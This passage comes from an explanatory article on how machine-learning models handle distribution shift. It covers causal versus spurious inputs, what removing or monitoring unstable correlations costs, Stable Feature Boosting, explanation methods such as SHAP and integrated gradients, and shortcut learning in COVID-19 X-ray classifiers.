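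### Why using everything worked so well

Nastl and Hardt doubt that the theorem's assumptions hold in data like theirs, though they don't dispute the theorem itself. Its guarantee covers arbitrarily large changes to the inputs, and the differences between American regions or insurance groups may be much milder. To see how large a shift would have to be for the causes to do better, they simulated data in which they could shift the outcome, the inputs or the confounders by any amount. The causes did better only when the shift was large and affected the anti-causal inputs alone. Otherwise, the full set of inputs did best.

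They also offer a simple explanation for the success of the full set of inputs. Suppose the domains are "positive reweightings" of one another, meaning that they contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. The most accurate yes-or-no rule in one domain is then the most accurate in all the others, so a developer should use every input to get as close to that rule as possible.

For example, suppose 40% of people with a certain combination of age, weight and blood pressure have diabetes, and a new region has three times as many such people. The best prediction for each of them is still that they don't have diabetes. It makes no difference that high blood pressure is an effect of diabetes.

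This works only if the proportions depend on the inputs and not also on the outcome. Suppose instead that, within each combination of inputs, the new region has twice as many people with diabetes for every person without it. In the group where 40% had diabetes, the share is now 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, and the best answer changes to yes. The observation also concerns the ideal rule, but Nastl and Hardt think it applies to their tasks because standard methods often come close to that rule on tables with fairly few columns. The argument would be less convincing for photographs, where networks can score equally well with very different rules.

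*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for Nastl and Hardt's results, attributing them to unmeasured confounders whose distribution differs between domains. When that distribution shifts, the correlation between an input and the outcome can change even if the input is a cause of the outcome. Causes then lose the stability that was the reason for preferring them.

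Suppose two hospitals give the same drug, and at both, each extra unit raises a patient's recovery score by 5 points. Patients at the first hospital get an average dose of 2 units and have an average score of 50. Patients at the second are sicker, so they get a higher average dose, 5 units, but still have a lower average score, 35. If doses vary little within each hospital, a model that predicts the score from the dose alone will learn that each extra unit *lowers* it by about 5 points. The model gets the sign of the effect wrong even though the dose is a cause of recovery.

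At a third hospital, where doctors give high doses to mildly ill patients, this model would predict poor recovery for patients who do very well. Adding the patient's temperature on admission could correct this, because temperature indicates how ill the patient is, even if it doesn't influence recovery. This proxy makes the model safer by helping it separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the illness.

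Reddy and colleagues simulated a case with this structure. The outcome rose with the input within each domain, but a model fitted to all the domains together learned the opposite relationship. Models trained with invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation had similar errors. When the researchers added summaries of each domain, such as the input's average and spread, the model recovered the correct direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden confounder improved its predictions further. They also proved that, when hidden confounders shift, the best possible predictor has to learn both the relationships specific to each domain and those common to all.

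They report signs of hidden confounding in real tables like those Nastl and Hardt used. This fits the finding about households and food stamps, since each American state sets its own eligibility rules and the data omit many details of a family's situation. It is harder to establish that hidden confounding explains the results of all 16 tasks, because nobody has measured the confounders and mild shifts would produce much the same pattern.

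Causal relationships can also differ between places even without confounding. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California, and they add that social scientists would expect such a difference. The effect of class size may depend on how many good teachers a state can hire.

### Where causal inputs have helped

The theorem concerns the worst domain, so methods based on it should do best when researchers measure accuracy there. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports this pattern for a method that tries to separate causes from effects. Its average accuracy across domains was about as good as its competitors', but it was more accurate than all of them in the worst domain. Someone who has to guarantee a minimum standard at every hospital might prefer such a method even if it is no more accurate on average.

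Nastl and Hardt themselves name some tasks where causal methods look promising. Two are image tasks, and one of these uses the camera-trap pictures on which Beery and colleagues' classifier failed at new locations. An animal's background can change completely from one camera to the next, a much stronger shift than those between American states.

They also mention the pneumonia patients with asthma, for whom researchers have proposed causal models. But the hospital in that case needs more than a forecast, so the example is weak evidence that relying on causes improves forecasts.

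Nastl and Hardt's last example comes from Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models did far better if the researchers had first grouped entries that measured the same thing, such as different codes for one vital sign. Nastl and Hardt count this as support for causal modelling only if the groups reflect causal relationships. One could equally explain the improvement without causes, since a patient's blood pressure stays the same when a hospital renames the column.

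More recent work suggests that causal knowledge helps most when developers use it as a guide without discarding every other input. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a model that uses only inputs identified as causal, trained on intensive care records of patients aged 75 or under and tested on older patients. The model predicted well for the older patients, but a version that also used the non-causal inputs did better.

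*CAFE* (2026) describes software that builds new inputs by combining existing ones, using a rough estimate of the causal structure to decide which combinations to try. Its developers tested it by artificially shifting the inputs in ways designed to leave the causal mechanisms intact, which favours a causal method. Under these shifts, it lost about a quarter to a third as much accuracy as methods guided by correlations alone.

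The software also did well on real census data, keeping 91% to 95% of its performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a competing method guided by correlations did worse than a model with the original inputs and no new combinations. This is evidence against using correlations to build elaborate inputs. It doesn't conflict with Nastl and Hardt's results, because they compared keeping inputs with removing them.

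### Which shifts favour which inputs

The theory and the experiments together suggest a choice of inputs for each kind of change.

| What changes in the new domain | Inputs to prefer |
|---|---|
| The mix of cases, while the outcome stays equally likely for each combination of inputs | All |
| How an effect of the outcome arises, by a small amount | All |
| How an effect of the outcome arises, by a large or unpredictable amount | The causes, and any effects that arise as before |
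| A hidden confounder | The causes, and proxies for the confounder |
| The rule that produces the outcome | No selection is reliable without data from the new domain |

A developer can sometimes tell in advance which row applies. For example, a developer who knows that a hospital is about to replace its scanners can expect a large change in how a disease appears in the image. Often, though, developers don't know how large the shift will be, and they can't infer it from a model's accuracy in the training domains.

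A developer can then use a few labelled cases from the new domain to make the choice. Kostin and colleagues prove that choosing reliably between two linear models takes a number of such cases roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' errors in the new domain. No procedure can do this with substantially fewer. Their method for reaching this number assumes plentiful training data and needs a minimum number of new cases, which grows with the number of inputs.

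In the skin cancer example, the model with all four inputs and the one without the first symptom differ by 0.83 at t = 3 and by 0.06 at t = 1. Telling them apart at t = 1, the smaller shift, therefore takes about 15 times as many cases, but choosing the wrong model does about a fifteenth as much harm.

Kostin and colleagues simulated this example with only four labelled cases from the new population. Their procedure relied on all four inputs when the shift was small and dropped the first symptom when it was large. At moderate shifts it often kept inputs it should have dropped, and its error rose above the stable model's. With eight cases, these mistakes became much smaller.

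## Can an unstable correlation still be used safely?

A developer who knows that a correlation varies from place to place can remove the input, keep it and watch for signs that the correlation has changed, or estimate the input's reliability again in each new place.

### What removal costs

Removing an input lowers accuracy if the input carries information that the others lack, as the cue does in the two-input example. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removal can lower accuracy even when the input adds no information.

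Their linear example has three ordinary inputs and a spurious one, s, which the other three determine exactly:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

The only training case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as it tends to in simple models.

Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2, and the sum of squared weights is 4. With s, it can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum to 2. Substituting the formula for s shows that this model predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The training case contained no information about z₂ or z₃. The model without s ignores both, while the model with s gives z₂ the correct weight and z₃ a badly wrong one.

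In a new case with z₁ = z₂ = 1 and z₃ = 0, the true outcome is 4. The model with s predicts 4, and the model without it predicts 2. If instead z₂ = 0 and z₃ = 1, the true outcome is still 4, but the model with s predicts 0 and the model without it predicts 2. Removing s therefore makes predictions worse for groups whose members differ mainly in z₂ and better for groups whose members differ mainly in z₃.

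Khani and Liang prove that removing s can raise the error on one test set and lower it on another, even when the data are balanced so that s is unrelated to the outcome in the training set and both test sets.

A similar pattern appeared in photographs of celebrities. A small network predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick, and one version also received an input indicating whether the person wore earrings. Each version learned from 1,000 labelled photographs, and the figures are averages over 50 runs.

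| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earring input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The model loses one point overall, but it gains 26 points for people with only earrings and loses 11 for people with both. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much a mistake matters in each group.

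The trade-off was worse in a test of abusive-comment detection. Khani and Liang removed 17 words for social groups from the inputs, and overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments containing the word "gay" but fell by 40 points on abusive ones containing it. Some comments are abusive only because of the group they mention, so a model that isn't given the word cannot recognise them as abusive.

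In the linear example, the damage comes from having too few training cases. In its summary of this work, the Stanford AI Lab recommends collecting more varied data. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the model with the earring input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a second model without that input on both sets. The second model was right 83.2% of the time overall and 58.7% for people with only earrings, so it kept most of the benefit of removing the input with almost no loss of average accuracy.

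### Suppressing one cue among several

Khani and Liang also show that removing one spurious input can make a model more sensitive to another. Suppose the single training case has an ordinary input and two spurious ones, all equal to 1, and the outcome is 2. The smallest weights that fit are ⅔ each. If the developer removes one spurious input, the weight on the other rises to 1.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, looked for this problem in image networks. They named the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Each picture in their dataset, UrbanCars, shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object, such as a fire hydrant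 for a city car or a cow for a country vehicle.

Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when the background, the object or both did not match the car. The table compares ordinary training with group DRO, a method that concentrates training on the groups of pictures where the error is largest. Forming the groups requires labels for the background, the object or both.

| Training method | Accuracy on the usual mix | Drop, unusual background | Drop, unusual object | Drop, both unusual |
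|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Suppressing the background more than doubled the drop for unusual objects, and suppressing the object doubled the drop for unusual backgrounds.

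Methods for finding the cue without labels had the same problem. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a first network briefly and then gives extra weight to the pictures it got wrong. After one pass through the data, the first network relied mostly on the background, so the method reduced the drop in accuracy for unusual backgrounds but increased it for unusual objects. After two passes, the first network relied more on the object than before, and the method reduced the drop for unusual objects but increased it for unusual backgrounds.

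Li and colleagues also found the problem in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to every test picture cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures with altered textures made networks rely less on texture but more on the watermark.

The last row of the table shows Li and colleagues' own remedy, which trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited picture, such as pictures with swapped backgrounds. Another layer sets how much weight each of these layers gets for a new picture. The remedy avoids the Whac-A-Mole effect on UrbanCars, but the developer has to know every kind of cue in advance and be able to edit it.

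Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains why suppressing one cue can lower accuracy on one group of pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car in a picture adds 3 points towards the right answer. The background adds 2 points if it matches the car and subtracts 2 if it doesn't, and the object adds or subtracts 4 in the same way. A picture with a usual background and an unusual object scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the network gets it right. If training suppresses the background, the score is 3 − 4 = −1 and the network gets it wrong. The weight on the object has not changed, but the network has lost a cue that happened to favour the right answer.

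If both cues are unusual, suppressing the background raises the score from −3 to −1. Alavi proves for a simple linear model that suppressing more cues never lowers accuracy for the worst-off group, although it can lower accuracy for other groups. The table is consistent with this, since group DRO reduced the drop with both cues unusual even when it had labels for only one of them.

Whether newer methods overcome the problem depends mostly on how completely they cover the cues. Alavi's method edits suspected cues in the training pictures and trains the network to give the same answer before and after the edit. It closed all the gaps on UrbanCars and raised accuracy in the worst group from 20.0% to 94.1% when both cues were edited exactly. Accuracy in that group was 72.0% when an image generator made the edits, largely because many of them failed to change the background. ShortcutProbe, another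 recent method, reached 88.5% on UrbanCars but did no better than ordinary training on Spawrious, the dataset of dogs and backgrounds. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that correcting a single cue on UrbanCars does not fully restore accuracy in the worst group.

Suppressing some cues does not protect against others. In a test with eight artificial cues, Alavi suppressed four, and accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only the remaining cues were misleading. Bad edits also reduce accuracy. In a task about birds, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits replaced the bird itself. Alavi's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI tools helped produce it, including its proofs and experiments, so these results deserve some caution until others repeat them.

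### Measuring a cue without labels

Removing the cue also loses any predictive value it might still have in a new place. A developer who has an input that stays reliable can sometimes work out how reliable the cue is in the new place without knowing any outcomes there.

In the two-input example, the shadow is right for 80% of patients everywhere, and the cue is right for a share p that varies. The inputs agree when both are right or both are wrong. Since their errors are independent, the share of patients for whom they agree is

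a = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, so p = (a − 0.2)/0.6.

A hospital can measure a, the share of patients for whom the inputs agree, from its X-rays alone. If a is 74%, then p is 0.54/0.6, or 90%, and the rule from the training hospital still works.

If the cue and the shadow agree for only 32% of patients, p is 20%, and the old rule would be wrong for 80% of patients. The model can still use the cue by reversing it. The reversed cue is right as often as the shadow, and the two agree for 68% of patients. For those patients, the answer is right with probability 0.64/0.68, or 94%. For the rest, it is right half the time. Overall accuracy is still 80%, the same as with the shadow alone, but the hospital knows which patients need a closer look. If p were 10%, reversing the cue would also raise overall accuracy to 90%.

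The estimate is less precise than one from labelled cases. With 1,000 patients and a p of 90%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 2 if the hospital knew every diagnosis. The margin grows as the stable input becomes less accurate. If the shadow were right only 55% of the time, the hospital would have to divide by 0.1 instead of 0.6, so a small error in the count would become a large error in p.

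### Stable Feature Boosting

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, turn this idea into a general method called Stable Feature Boosting. In the training domains, a network learns two sets of features. A stable predictor uses the first set, and a penalty such as the one from invariant risk minimization pushes that set's relationship with the outcome to be the same in every domain. The second set may relate to the outcome differently in each domain. Another penalty pushes the two sets toward independence among cases with the same label. The developer then calibrates the stable predictor.

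Applying the method in a new domain takes five steps. The numbers come from the hospital where the cue is right 20% of the time and half the patients are ill.

1. The stable predictor gives each unlabelled patient a probability of illness, which serves as a provisional label. This is 0.8 for patients with a shadow and 0.2 for the others.
2. The method estimates how reliable these labels are. If a computer drew a yes-or-no label with each patient's probability, it would label a share ε₁ of ill patients as ill and a share ε₀ of healthy patients as healthy. Here both are 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
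3. A second model learns to predict the provisional labels from the unstable inputs. Among patients with the cue, the average provisional label is 0.392.
4. The method corrects this figure for the errors in the provisional labels. Writing Ŷ for the provisional label and U for the unstable inputs, the correction is P(Y = 1 | U) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1)/(ε₀ + ε₁ − 1). Here it gives 0.072/0.36, which is the true 20%.
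5. The method combines the two predictions by adding their log odds and subtracting the log odds of illness in the whole population, so that the overall rate does not count twice. A patient with a shadow but no cue has odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%.

The correction works only if the stable and unstable inputs are independent given the label. Among ill patients, the cue must be as common with a shadow as without one, and the same must hold among healthy patients. The stable predictor must also be well calibrated in the new domain and do better than chance there. Eastwood and colleagues prove that under these conditions, with enough unlabelled cases, the method makes the best possible predictions from both sets of inputs. The stable predictor can be weak, but the weaker it is, the more cases the method needs.

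Their experiments compare accuracy in new domains.

| Test | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization | Stable Feature Boosting, before adapting | After adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, inputs independent given the label | 9.9% | 74.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
| Artificial data, inputs not independent | 11.6% | 69.6% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| Coloured digits | 27.9% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
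| Photographs | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Art | 79.3% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| Cartoons | 74.3% | 75.4% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Sketches | 65.4% | 65.6% | 69.7% | 71.8% |

The first row is close to the two-input example. The stable input is right 75% of the time, while the other is right 95% or 70% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Reversing the unstable input's predictions would make them right 90% of the time in the test, and adapting raised accuracy almost to that level. With the coloured digits, a model trained on true labels from the new domain scored 89.9%, only slightly more than the adapted model.

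The correction accounts for part of this success. On the coloured digits, one round of adaptation without correction or calibration reached 78.0%, and the correction alone raised that to 83.4%. Calibrating the stable predictor and repeating the process several times produced the rest.

The stable predictor matters too. When an ordinary model retrained on its own guesses for the first artificial dataset, its accuracy stayed at 9.9%. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that this kind of training can reinforce a model's mistakes.

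The gains are much smaller on the four picture styles, where nobody built in a cue that reverses. On tissue images from five hospitals, Eastwood and colleagues found that all the methods did about equally well when properly tuned. The method can therefore make use of a strong but unstable cue in designed data, but there is little evidence yet that it helps hospitals. *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* (2024) applies the same steps to graphs, which are data made of linked items.

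### When the inputs make the same mistakes

Suppose that in a new hospital the cue is no better than chance, with p at 50%, and is wrong for every patient whose shadow is misleading. An old scanner that distorts both might have this effect. Both inputs are then right for 50% of patients and both wrong for 20%, so they agree for 70%. The formula gives a p of 0.5/0.6, or 83%. The model would therefore follow the cue whenever the two disagreed and be right for only 50% of patients, while the shadow alone would be right for 80%.

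If the errors never coincide, the estimate of p is wrong in the other direction. The inputs then agree for 30% of patients and the formula gives a p of 17%, so the model reverses a cue that carries no information by itself, and its accuracy is again 50%.

Collecting more unlabelled X-rays would not help, because a hospital with a p of 50% and shared errors can have the same mix of shadows and cues as one with a p of 83% and independent errors. Eastwood and colleagues prove the general point with two independent coin tosses as inputs. One outcome occurs only when both coins land heads, and another only when the first lands heads and the second tails. Both outcomes are related to the first coin in the same way but to the second in opposite ways, so you can't tell which outcome you are predicting from its relationship with the first coin.

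Their method still did well in the second row of the table, where the inputs are not independent given the label. They suggest that this dependence may be weak in the test domain, or that some weaker condition than independence is enough. Nobody has yet identified that condition, so a developer can't check for it.

A change in how common the disease is can also cause trouble. At the training hospital, where half the patients are ill, a patient with a shadow has an 80% chance of illness. At a hospital where 10% are ill, that chance is only 31% (0.08/0.26), even if the shadow still appears in 80% of ill patients and is absent in 80% of healthy ones. Provisional labels of 0.8 would then be far too high. This is a realistic concern, since pneumonia rates at the hospitals that Zech and colleagues studied ranged from 1% to 34%.

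### Watching for a change

A hospital that keeps the cue can monitor how many patients have each input, how many the model classifies as ill, and how often the inputs agree, all without knowing who is ill. A new scanner or a different mix of wards could change any of these counts.

The agreement rate is useful even if the errors are not independent. The shadow is misleading for 20% of patients, and the cue's agreement with the shadow can differ from its agreement with the true label only for those patients. So p is within 20 percentage points of a. If the inputs agree for 32% of patients, p is between 12% and 52%. The hospital should then stop following the cue, although it can't be sure that reversing it would help. Any agreement rate below 60% means that the cue has become less reliable than the shadow.

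A steady count is less informative. If the inputs keep agreeing for 74% of patients, p could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, so the cue could have lost most of its value without any change in the count.

These limits also assume that the shadow has stayed reliable. Suppose a new scanner reduces the shadow's accuracy to 50% while the cue remains right 90% of the time. The two inputs now agree for half the patients, so the formula estimates the cue's accuracy at 50%. The hospital would then discard the reliable cue and keep the faulty shadow. The alarm correctly signals a change but doesn't show which input is at fault.

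Some changes can't be detected from the model's inputs. If a hospital began to record possible pneumonia as pneumonia, as Mount Sinai did, the X-rays and all the counts would stay the same, but the model's error rate would change.

A model that keeps adapting needs its own checks. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests EATA, a method that updates an image classifier during use, on damaged pictures whose mix of categories keeps changing. With aggressive updates, the classifier collapsed in four of eight runs. As a collapse developed, the provisional labels covered fewer and fewer categories. A developer can see this without any true labels, but it too is only a reason to investigate, because a new place may really have fewer categories.

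A hospital can measure the cue's reliability directly with a small number of true labels. If the cue is right 90% of the time, 100 labelled patients are enough to estimate its reliability to within about 6 percentage points, which easily rules out 54%. The hospital should choose these patients at random, because those whose diagnosis doctors happen to confirm may be unusual. It should also avoid using outcomes that the model's advice has influenced, such as survival after a treatment decision. For pneumonia, radiologists could label the sample without seeing the model's answers.

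## How can one find out which correlations a model uses?

A hospital can remove a cue, monitor it or re-estimate its reliability only if someone knows that the model uses it. In an additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues fitted to data from pneumonia patients, a doctor can see this from the model's curves. An image network has millions of weights and no such curves, so developers apply a separate method after training to produce what researchers call a post-hoc explanation.

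### Scores for each input

To measure permutation importance, a developer shuffles one input among the test cases, so that each patient gets another patient's value, and records how much worse the model does. In the two-input example, shuffling the cue lowers accuracy in the training hospital from 90% to 50%. Shuffling the shadow doesn't lower it at all, because the model's yes-or-no answer always follows the cue. But the shadow does affect the model's confidence, and shuffling it raises the average squared error of the predicted probabilities from about 0.075 to 0.114. An input's importance therefore depends on how the developer scores the model, and a developer who checks only accuracy might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the shadow.

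SHAP, a widely used tool, scores the inputs for a single case. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. The order can matter, so it averages these changes over all possible orders. For a patient with both the shadow and the cue, the odds of illness are 4 × 9 = 36 to 1. In log odds, the average output is 0, and SHAP scores the shadow at about 1.4 and the cue at about 2.2, which add up to about 3.6, the natural logarithm of 36.

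Both kinds of score describe what the model does with its inputs. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, warns against reading them as a list of what drives the outcome. Scott Lundberg, who created SHAP, is a co-author.

They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription company and fitted a model to predict who would renew. SHAP ranked the customer's discount, the amount spent on advertising to them and the number of bugs they had reported as the three most important inputs. According to the scores, reporting more bugs raised the predicted chance of renewal and a larger discount lowered it.

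Because Dillon and colleagues wrote the simulation, they knew the true effects. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one slightly reduces it. But customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they are also more likely to report them. Discounts slightly increase renewal, but the sales staff give the largest ones to customers who seem least interested. In both cases, the need for the product is a confounder, which is missing from the data.

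Advertising has no effect on renewal either, but the model relies on it even though all its confounders are in the data. The company spends more on customers who use the product heavily or have recently upgraded, and both of these raise renewal. Because the fitting method favours simple models, the model uses advertising as a summary of the other two inputs. The result looks plausible, so a manager might discover the error only after raising the advertising budget.

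The scores are still useful to a finance department that wants to forecast revenue, since customers who report bugs do renew more often. But a team looking for ways to keep customers needs a causal estimate. For advertising, Dillon and colleagues predicted spending and renewal from the confounders, checked whether the unexplained parts were related, and correctly found no evidence of an effect. This method would not work for bug reports, because it requires data on the confounders.

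The model did estimate the effect of the regional economy well. In the simulation, the economy is unrelated to the other inputs and to anything unmeasured, which is rare in real data unless someone has run an experiment.

### Heatmaps

For image networks, developers use attribution methods, which give every pixel of a particular image a score, and display the scores as a heatmap. They would learn little from shuffling a single pixel, because the same pixel may show a rib in one X-ray and empty background in another.

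The simplest method calculates the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. This can miss important pixels. Suppose the output rises by 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At a brightness of 3, the gradient is zero, even though turning the pixel black would lower the output by 1.

Integrated gradients fixes this by following the output all the way from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, to the actual image x. The score of pixel i is

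(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where f is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image. In the example, the pixel differs from black by 3 and the average gradient along the way is 1/3, so its score is 1, as it should be.

But if the actual pixel is black, the first factor is zero, and so is the score. With a black baseline, the method can't highlight the black letters of a label, however much the network depends on them. One remedy is to use many real images as baselines and average the scores.

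Even an accurate heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced the network's prediction. If the lungs are highlighted, the cause could be a sign of disease or the sharpness of the image in that area.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

In early 2020, researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks and investigated what those networks used to detect the disease (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

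DeGrave and colleagues took their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another, as the earlier studies typically had. Their 408 positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and they drew the negative ones from more than 112,000 NIH images. In data like these, any systematic difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

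The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Valencia images, where the positive and negative cases came from the same region, and these also did badly on images from elsewhere. Simpler models had the same problem, as did networks tested on data in which an X-ray was labelled positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

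This made shortcuts likely but didn't identify them, so the researchers made heatmaps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers that show the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, which radiologists don't normally use to look for COVID-19.

Next, they trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The translated images had changes in the lungs that matched what radiologists look for, but also different side markers and brightness at the borders. This method reveals differences between two sets of images, but a classifier may not use all of them. DeGrave and colleagues therefore gave the translated images to their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. Together, the changes were enough to flip the answer, but the test didn't show how much each one contributed.

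To test the side markers alone, they edited one positive and one negative X-ray by hand to swap their markers, then ran the classifier again. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one.

A drop of 5.63 in log odds divides the odds by about 280. If the network had given the positive image a 99% chance of COVID-19, it would now give 26%. A rise of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million, so a marker in the corner would raise a patient's predicted chance from one in 10,000 to 99%.

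Any crude edit might change a network's output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size between the images. Their significance levels imply that none of these swaps lowered the output for the positive image as much as swapping the marker did, and that only four raised the output for the negative image more. In another test, they moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to be in the positive images. This raised the log odds by 6.57, more than almost all random patches did.

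The edits are the study's strongest evidence that the networks used these cues. But they show this only for particular images, and they don't measure how much of the networks' accuracy came from each cue.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. They reason that half of the performance disappeared in the new hospitals, and that some of the rest may have come from shortcuts that work in both the original and new hospitals, as a chest tube might for predicting a collapsed lung. In both datasets, patient positioning differed between positive and negative images, and networks could recognise a patient's sex from the X-rays. Their conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on such shortcuts.

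### Editing text

Editing is easier to automate with text, because a program can check whether a word has been removed. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) first uses a language model to read training examples and propose surface patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run. It then keeps the patterns that correlate with an answer in each of two separate parts of the data.

In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, the word "never" is one such pattern. The odds that the sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high when it is present. This doesn't show that a classifier trained on MNLI uses the word, so Ravuru and Srivastava test the classifier in two steps. They first check whether it gives the answer associated with the pattern unusually often on pairs that contain the pattern but for which that answer is wrong. If it does, a second language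 model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a third checks that the meaning is unchanged. They count the pattern as a shortcut if the probability of the associated answer then falls by more than a set amount and the fall is statistically significant.

The test confirmed that the network BERT used nine of ten suspected patterns, and that RoBERTa, a related network trained on the same sentence pairs, used six. RoBERTa didn't rely on the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. For a classifier of film reviews, the test found none of the suspected patterns in use, and retraining the classifier to avoid them did not help.

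The number of separate shortcuts is less certain. When an example contained several patterns, the rewriting model by default removed them together, and each pattern was credited with any effect if its own test confirmed that it was gone. The effect of one pattern could therefore count as evidence for another.

Tests of the data alone can't distinguish between BERT and RoBERTa in this way. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks called detectives to test whether a cue, such as sharpness or contrast, is enough to separate positive from negative COVID-19 X-rays. Each cue was enough in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither was enough in three collections assembled by medical professionals. A developer should know this before training, but the test shows only that a shortcut is available.

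A model's reliance on a cue also depends on how often the cue appears in the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a coloured patch to a share of the dog pictures in a training set, then adds the same patch to test pictures of ships. As the share rises, the network misclassifies more of the patched ships. It also misclassifies more ordinary dogs, because they lack the patch.

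### Concepts inside a network

People think about images in terms of features such as tags and stripes. Concept methods look for these features in a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input.

One such method, TCAV, needs one set of images that contain the concept, say a hospital tag, and another set without it. It records the activations of one layer for both sets and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's weights define a direction, and moving the activations in that direction should have the same effect on the layer as making the tag more prominent. TCAV then calculates whether a small step in this direction would raise the network's score for a class, such as arthritis.

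The second step is necessary because a network can represent a concept without using it. Suppose a network that screens job applicants computes one number for experience and another for gender, and the final score is twice the first plus zero times the second. A classifier trained on the activations could detect gender perfectly, yet changing the gender number would not change anyone's score. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* and say that a model relies on a concept only if changing the concept would change the model's output.

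With TCAV, a person has to choose which concepts to test. Sparse autoencoders may make this unnecessary. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can recognise.

*Aligned Training* (2026) reports results on a benchmark for this. A classifier learns to predict people's professions from an autoencoder's features, using data in which profession is correlated with gender. The testers then set the features that encode gender to zero and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. If accuracy is high, the autoencoder has separated gender from profession well enough to remove one without damaging the other. On a small language model, autoencoders trained with the paper's method did better than standard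 ones at every level of sparsity. But the testers already know that gender is the cue, so the benchmark does not test whether they would have noticed an unknown one.

Fel and colleagues go further by automating the search for spurious concepts in chest X-rays. They then train the network not to rely on the concepts found, and report that accuracy in the worst-off group of patients rose to the highest possible level. This result is promising, but measuring accuracy in that group requires labels for the cue, which a hospital that did not suspect a problem would not have.

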